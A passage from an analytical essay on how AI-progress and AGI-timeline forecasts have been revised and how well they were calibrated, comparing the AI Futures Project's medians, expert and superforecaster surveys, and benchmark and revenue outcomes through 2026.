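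The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a larger group of people the same question in 2025 and 2026, but the question was about AI's importance in 2040, not when human-level AI would arrive. Average answers rose only slightly, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

The rest went in both directions, so much of the individual movement cancelled out. Some of it may be noise, since people who estimate the same thing twice rarely give the same number. But the share of experts who chose "technology of the century" as the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century".

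### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Few people publish enough dated forecasts for readers to track how their views change. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project do, and the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) sets out their record. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

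Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The first two dates are estimates based on the chance he gave to arrival by 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return". Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and reached 2032 by the end of 2024. He thinks one intermediate revision came partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

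Their later revisions, with the reasons they gave, were:

| Who and when | Change in median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | An argument that AI would still have gaps to close after mastering benchmarks |
| Lifland, April 2025 | 2032 to 2031 | Two versions of the team's model gave early dates for a superhuman programmer |
| Lifland, July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
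| Kokotajlo, August 2025 | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| Lifland, November 2025 | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 to January 2026 | End of 2029 to December 2030 | Events were moving more slowly than in the team's scenario, *AI 2027* |
| Both, April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress by AI programming agents |
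| The team, August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Three ways of extrapolating gave similar dates |
| The team, November 2026 | A 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 | Mainly a report that AI was already speeding up AI research |

Several newspapers made the 2025 delay look bigger than it was by comparing 2027, which had been the team's single most likely year, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, but counting from 2027 gives three and a half.

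The April 2026 revision shows how sensitive such dates are to the assumptions behind them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take humans. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought AI would have to reach, at 80% success, to fully automate coding, from three years to one year, because a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

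The best AI could then manage about an hour and a half. Getting from there to three working years takes 12 doublings, or five and a half years at the old pace. Getting to one working year takes 10.4 doublings, or three and a half years at the new pace. Two adjustments that each sound modest bring the date forward by two years. (The team's full model allows the doubling itself to speed up, so its dates are earlier than these.)

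Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 of them, counting the Metaculus community as one. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The forecasters define AGI differently. They were also reading much the same news, so their revisions are far from independent evidence.

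The largest recent change followed a METR report on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The whole team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at only 50%.

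The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts his public case for a wait of several decades with Lifland's case for a much shorter one. In a November 2026 debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If full automation had the same chance of arriving each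 year until it happened, a median of 2040 would imply only about a 10% chance before 2029. The two events aren't identical, but Erdil seems to think the transition will come either very soon or much later.

### Does the zigzag show overreaction?

A forecaster whose next revision is unpredictable will reverse direction fairly often, so moving a date later and then earlier is not enough to show overreaction to news. Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed less often than such a forecaster would. Excluding the slight change in August 2026, each made nine revisions between their first recorded median and November 2026. That gives sixteen pairs of successive revisions between them, and in twelve pairs both revisions went the same way. By the test that Nordhaus applied to economic forecasts, this looks more like underreaction than overreaction.

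These forecasts are weak evidence about whether experts update too slowly or too fast. The two forecasters work together and influence each other, and we should expect some runs of later dates when AGI doesn't arrive. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. If AGI had a known, constant chance of arriving each year, a year without it would account for one year of that shift. If the chance were constant but unknown, it would account for two. The remaining year and a half or more must have come from other news or from rethinking the forecast.

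We can also check belief movement by converting the medians into probabilities of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030. If we assume for simplicity that Kokotajlo had a constant hazard rate in mind each time, his medians imply a probability of 81% in January 2025, followed by 70%, 57%, 54% and 50% over the next year. The implied probability is 64% in April 2026 and, if his median was the middle of his team's range, 92% in November.

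The squared changes in his forecast add up to about 0.13, while p(1 − p) fell by about 0.08, from 0.15 to 0.07. His forecast moved more than his gain in certainty would justify on average. But 0.13 is ordinary, because a rational forecaster who starts at 81% averages 0.15 of movement by the time the answer is known.

Uncertainty does not have to fall with every update. A forecaster commenting for the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should on average make the team more certain, "or else we're messing something up". But the forecaster added that uncertainty could easily rise if AGI began to look further away, because the probability would then spread over more years.

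The reasons for the revisions are more informative than their size. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's old model had, in significant part because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Eleven months later, the team moved its dates earlier, mainly because METR had found a large speed-up. The team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up and was then surprised by how large it was, which is the best evidence in the record that the 2025 revision went too far.

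The team may have gone too far the other way in November. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November at less than 4%. If a report like METR's is six times as likely when the speed-up is that large as when it isn't, the chance rises from 4% to only 20%. To raise it to 70%, the report would have to be 56 times as likely, and METR itself would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

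Lifland and colleagues reasonably concluded that the model itself was probably wrong. They looked for what it had missed and checked the result with simpler extrapolations, most of which put a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they instead kept the old model and used only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. That date depends more than the others on treating METR's uncertain estimate as a fact, so the simpler methods deserve more trust.

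The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people have updated both too slowly and too fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. But he also writes that many of the revisions correct an earlier failure to update, since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, likewise found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. If they are right, a large revision in November could be a late response to old evidence even if it looked like an overreaction to one report.

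Forecasters sometimes change their dates without new evidence. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked their numbers and moved closer to Lifland, saying that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". A one-year difference between two such forecasts may mean very little.

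After charting everyone's revisions, FutureSearch admitted to having a feeling about which way the next one would go. Forecasters can guess the direction of their next revision without making a mistake, as Carlsmith's election example showed, but it would be a mistake to expect their probability to be higher on average after the revision than it is now.

### What only the outcome can settle

Nobody yet knows whether Kokotajlo's early 2025 forecast of 2027 was more accurate than his forecast a year later of December 2030. If AGI arrives in 2028, both forecasts will have been within about three years, and his move to a later date will look like a mistake. If it arrives in 2040, the move will look like good judgement that he later abandoned. Neither outcome will show whether he weighed the evidence well at the time.

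Whether AGI arrives by the next predicted date will be weaker evidence about which forecasters to trust than people expect. For example, one forecaster might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and another might give it 10%. If it arrives by then, the evidence will favour the first by 5 to 1, but if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the second by only 1.8 to 1. In that case, someone who had trusted them equally should be 64% confident in the second.

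The parts of the argument that people can check sooner are more useful. One is METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research, which the November revision relied on. As more companies let outsiders measure the speedup, people will be better able to judge whether that estimate was accurate.

A policy change could also make the forecasts impossible to check. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. The team is also urging companies and governments to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and if they do, AGI's failure to arrive in 2027 will not show whether the forecast was right. The team admits it had not made the assumption about speed clear before August. Some members had already been assuming it and others may not have been, so part of any change in the forecasts since April could come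 from the new definition.

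## Were recent forecasts of AI progress calibrated?

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but many forecasts about narrower AI achievements can now be checked. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, sometimes by a wide margin. But one large survey's forecasts for 2025 were close on several tests, and the heads of AI companies have often overestimated progress.

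When forecasters give a whole range instead of a single best guess, an analyst can check their calibration by noting where each outcome falls in the range. If the forecasts are calibrated, about half the outcomes should fall above the median and about a tenth below the 10th percentile. One wrong best guess isn't enough to show poor calibration.

### Contests on maths and exam questions

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked superforecasters on the website Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH (high-school competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects). According to Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected a MATH score of about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected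 57%, and the best model scored 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did.

The forecasters had a reason for a low median. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset," which introduced the MATH benchmark in early 2021, reported a best score of about 7% and warned that scores were rising very slowly as models got larger. But the benchmark was only months old when the forecasts were made, so nobody had a trend long enough to justify such a narrow range.

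The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked similar questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
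| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These outcomes weren't independent, because improvements in language models help with all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. Even if the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four couldn't exceed the smallest number in each column. At that limit, the result is still a bad surprise for the superforecasters, though it could be ordinary bad luck for the experts.

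The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

### Why the 2016 survey looked better than the 2022 survey

Surveys in 2016 and 2022 asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range, because they had been too confident about the video game Angry Birds.

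The 2022 forecasts looked poorly calibrated. AI had already reached nine milestones, all before the median forecast date and eight of them outside the 90% range. It had reached some of these before the researchers answered. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so when Alexander checked the forecasts in 2023, he could identify those that were too slow but not those that were too fast. The dates to which researchers gave a 10% chance are better evidence. If they were calibrated, AI should have reached no more than about three of the 32 milestones before those dates. It reached eight, or at least five without the three that it had reached before the survey. However, Alexander's judges credited five of the new milestones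 to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, so the researchers' failure to anticipate them is closer to one error than to five.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable and would have chosen the same wait in any year. The typical milestone date slipped by three years between the surveys, half of the six years it would have slipped if every respondent had kept the same wait. That slip doesn't show carelessness, since a forecaster who assumed a known constant hazard rate would also have kept the same wait.

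The researchers revised their mathematics forecast by almost three decades, but still not by enough. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and by 2022 they expected it in 2037. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs verified by formal checking programs, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The 2016 forecasts looked balanced when Alexander graded them partly because milestones like this one were still unresolved.

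The forecasting site Metaculus had a more mixed record. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors roughly cancelled. Their ranges were also too narrow on the optimistic side. Of the outcomes that fell below the median forecast, more than half fell below the 10th percentile, compared with the one in five expected from calibrated forecasts.

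### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and 421 answered. They were not typical experts. Most had five years of AI experience or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
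|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
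| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(The second starting values for SWE-bench and FrontierMath include results from o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, which is the level of a human expert's solution.)

For each measure, between 111 and 149 people gave a range they were 80% confident would contain the result. About 77% of all the ranges did, which is very close to 80%. But the revenue forecasts were seriously overconfident, with just over half of the ranges containing the result.

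Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid publishing high ones, since skill at hacking contests might attract scrutiny. Others didn't extend the trend in past scores. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores, partly because they expected companies to train hard for a test that features in their advertising.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The 30% forecast was the furthest off, because respondents had underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training.

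Some of the revenue error came from the questionnaire. It gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the year-end total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to the year-end total gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold.

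This error may come from outdated data, though it resembles anchoring. Cotra, who took part, concluded in Planned Obsolescence that she must have multiplied the survey's figure by a growth rate. Someone who does that with an outdated figure reasons correctly from bad data, whereas an anchored forecaster would go wrong even with current data. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by randomly giving respondents either the August or the December figure, with its date and growth rate.

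Taken together, the FrontierMath forecasts were very close to the actual result because two errors offset each other. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Epoch AI's writer, who made the same mistake as the later group, calls it slight overupdating. The mistake is partly excusable because o3 scored about 24% in OpenAI's own tests, but nearer 19% in Epoch AI's, which determined the final result.

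### How Todd scored each group

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had usually overestimated it a little.

Todd included his own forecasts, some of which he had made for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. These are the main comparisons:

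| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI-assisted share of work tasks, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
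| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: about 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached by spring 2026 |

His FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's. But the score he predicted in August 2025 for the end of 2026 was lower than the median AI Digest forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasters with shorter timelines had already published a much better estimate.

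In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest software task that AI could do with 80% success by the end of the year. METR's measure then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, slower than the 5.5 months Kokotajlo had started from before his April revision. The median expert named 2030 for eight-hour tasks. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 more doublings, so the experts expected about one doubling in the rest of 2026 and then at least three years for the next. The two answers look more like caution about distant dates than a considered prediction of a slowdown, though the experts could have had reasons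 to expect one. Superforecasters, who had been the most sceptical in 2022, named 2028 and so now expected faster progress than the experts.

### The open problems that AI solved in 2026

The most surprising outcome was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October.

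The 28-year error in the median date overstates how wrong the forecast was. If the typical researcher assumed a constant hazard rate, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, so the outcome was unlikely under the forecast but not ruled out.

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. Spread evenly, that is about 4% for the first year, almost the same as the survey's figure. The two groups would therefore have been about equally surprised by September 2026, even though the panel's forecast for 2040 sounds far more optimistic than the survey's 2054. Todd had given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

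A single success can't show that any of these probabilities was unreasonable, but it does favour people who gave higher ones. Someone who gave a 28% chance by September 2026 would have considered the outcome seven times as probable as someone who gave 4%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

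Todd attributed his error to assuming a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. The assumption was reasonable, and it gave him grounds to discount rising benchmark scores. Many protein specialists made a similar assumption when they expected pattern learning to fall short of atomic accuracy.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago he and even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He has updated accordingly, and complains about people who replace each sign with a harder one once AI reaches it. Tetlock found the same behaviour in political experts. However, Aaronson is relying on memory, and without written probabilities nobody can calculate how far his colleagues should have updated.

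### Did the revenue forecasts survive OpenAI's restatement?

A company's total revenue depends on the accounting method, even though revenue seems easier to score than mathematical ability. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, says that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, not the $70 billion that news outlets had reported in September. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve.) When a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI. The $50 billion figure is for the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

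Todd's conclusion holds up. He puts Anthropic's September revenue at around $65 billion, so OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in about $115 billion by their own methods of counting revenue, or $135 billion if both used Anthropic's. Using OpenAI's method for both would lower the total by an unknown amount, but it would fall below the superforecasters' $90 billion only if partners kept more than 38% of the revenue Anthropic counts, which seems unlikely.

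The restatement matters more for forecasts at the high end. Todd's own median for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. From $135 billion, that requires growth of 67% in three months, and from $115 billion it requires 96%. He had already called this the one forecast that might prove too optimistic, and it now looks worse. (His figure may include other companies, but they would have to be very large to close the gap.)

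Cotra's January 2026 forecast looks much better. She predicted $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described the $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion.

### Two mistakes behind the slow forecasts

Todd traces his errors to two habits. One was forecasting AI progress halfway between a fast trend and a slow one. He often did this because AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last.

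Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks, and that the length of task it can do doubles every six months on the slow trend and every four months on the fast one. After two years, it could do 16-hour tasks on the slow trend and 64-hour tasks on the fast one. A forecaster who assumes five doublings, halfway between the slow trend's four and the fast trend's six, would predict 32 hours and be wrong by a factor of two whichever trend continues.

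If the two trends are equally likely, splitting the difference at 32 hours gives a defensible median, as long as the forecaster's range includes both 16 and 64. It would be a mistake to give a narrow range around 32, or to keep splitting the difference as evidence arrives. After one year, the slow trend predicts 4 hours and the fast one 8. If the result is 8, and measurements typically stray from the trend by half a doubling, the likelihood ratio is about 7 in favor of the fast trend. The forecaster should then be 88% confident in the fast trend and raise the two-year forecast to nearly 64 hours. Todd says he had corrected this error by the end of 2025, which is about as soon as the evidence allowed.

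His second mistake was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. AI's abilities often improve by a steady multiple, so a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. If a score rose from 2% to 4% in six months, someone using a linear scale would expect it to rise only another two points in the next six.

Scores can't keep doubling, since they stop at 100%. A common solution is to double the odds of a correct answer instead:

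| Time after reaching 4% | Two points every six months | Odds double every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10% | 25% |
| 3 years | 16% | 73% |

Using the right scale would have helped with FrontierMath, but not reliably. During 2025 the best score rose from 19%, which Epoch AI measured for o3, to 41%, roughly tripling the odds. Another year at that pace gives 67% at the end of 2026, far below the 94% that AI reached by September. A forecaster who started from the 2% score just before o3 would have seen the odds rise about 34-fold in 2025 and predicted 96%. The forecast depends almost entirely on whether o3's sudden jump is counted as part of the trend. Todd adds that he had put too little weight on progress speeding up further.

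### Did forecasters learn?

A forecaster who was too slow last year should correct for it this year. Arranging the forecasts by the date people made them gives a mixed answer:

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Superforecasters on Hypermind | 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 50% |
| 2022 | Steinhardt | Ranges for MATH and MMLU in July 2023 | At his 41st and 66th percentiles |
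| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result | It happened |
| Around the end of 2024 | AI Digest respondents | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| August 2025 | Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| January 2026 | Cotra | AI does 24-hour tasks with 50% success by the end of 2026 | Cotra judged it too low by early March |
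| April–May 2026 | Panel experts | 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

Steinhardt missed badly in 2021, but when he made new forecasts a year later, both results fell near the middle of his ranges. The tournament's superforecasters could have learned the same lesson. They were still forecasting in late 2022, months after the best model had scored 50% on MATH, yet they still underestimated progress. This is the strongest evidence of underreaction among the resolved AI forecasts.

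The tournament's experts first gave a fairly high estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, then lowered it after talking to the other forecasters, as a reader of Cotra's 2023 post pointed out. Both groups ended up between $100 million and $180 million. In 2023, Cotra expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. If she was roughly right, the discussion made the experts less accurate.

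Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue. In January 2026 she gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If she was calibrated, AI should do about four of the first five and one of the second five. By mid-August it had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon as well as a child and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. It seemed on track to make a short video, and she couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

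Only the mathematics task looked done among the harder ones. AI had found results good enough for a top journal, but Cotra wasn't sure it could write the paper well enough. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding. Her probabilities implied almost exactly these counts for December, but AI reached them four and a half months early. She estimates that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted.

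Forecasters often seem to have learned the current level of AI's abilities, and sometimes its current pace of progress, but they have had more trouble allowing for changes in that pace.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The heads of AI companies have a poor record on specific dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. Only the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

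This sounds much worse than Todd's conclusion that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He measured how late their predictions came true, whereas the Ledger counts a prediction as missed if it hasn't come true by its deadline. Todd suggests that when a company leader said "six months", people should have expected six to 18 months. A leader whose predictions all came true a year late would look good by his standard but score zero on the Ledger. The Ledger also collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

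The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated 70% to 90%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, one year of its events takes about 18 months, and at 90% it takes about 13.

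AI 2027 had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the scenario's $18 billion for the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined such results in two ways to estimate how fast progress was relative to the scenario. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, and averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. Neither figure measures calibration, because the scenario described the team's single most likely path, which was earlier than their median forecast.

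Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and he says it has. The AI Digest respondents overestimated how worried the public would become about technology. These results fit Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI becomes more impressive as quickly as the optimists expect, but more useful as slowly as the pessimists expect. Revenue is an exception, since even respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 underestimated how much customers would pay for the existing ones.

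### How much can these scores prove?

Most of the forecasts depend on the same thing, how quickly the best models improve. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rise together, perhaps because they all measure one underlying ability. If each pair of forecast errors has a correlation of r, then n forecasts carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

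n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.7. With a hundred benchmarks it is still only 2.

A run of low forecasts in one period can't prove miscalibration, because the misses may share a cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will speed up over the next year, and that if it does, all twenty benchmarks in a set will beat the median forecast. A critic who treats the benchmarks as independent would calculate that twenty such misses had less than a one in a million chance. The true chance was 30%, as the forecaster had estimated, because a single speed-up would cause all twenty.

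Forecasts from several periods are better evidence about calibration than forecasts on several benchmarks. If three successive speed-ups each had a 30% chance, the chance of all three was about 3%. But the forecaster should have raised the 30% after the first speed-up, so a third surprise of the same size would suggest faulty updating as well as bad luck. Superforecasters' record since 2021 somewhat fits this pattern of repeated surprise. The pattern fits people who forecast AI regularly less well, because their forecasts were close in 2023 and 2025.

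Many of the scores for 2026 also came too soon. Todd graded forecasts for December in October, and Cotra graded hers in August. Before a forecast falls due, an analyst can see that it was too low if AI has already passed it, but usually can't confirm that it was too high. Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey had the same problem. The remaining forecasts fall due on December 31, including Todd's forecast of $225 billion and Cotra's forecasts about weddings and festival films. The results will probably then be a little less skewed toward forecasts that were too low.

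The choice of benchmarks also leaves far more room for forecasts to be too low than too high, because people write forecasting questions about new tests on which AI scores badly. A record score can overstate what AI can do. The expert panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of the superforecasters didn't think an AI win would mean much. The human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, and many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where data are plentiful. New AI systems also get a try every two weeks. If fifty systems each had an independent 2% chance of winning by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions,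 has an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is correct.

Solving an open mathematical problem is harder to dismiss in this way, because a proof counts however many attempts it took. The researchers who forecast 2054 also chose that date without a benchmark that could have misled them. But they lacked a list of the earlier results that should have made them change the date, such as a gold medal at the Olympiad or a score of 90% on FrontierMath, with the new date they would give after each.
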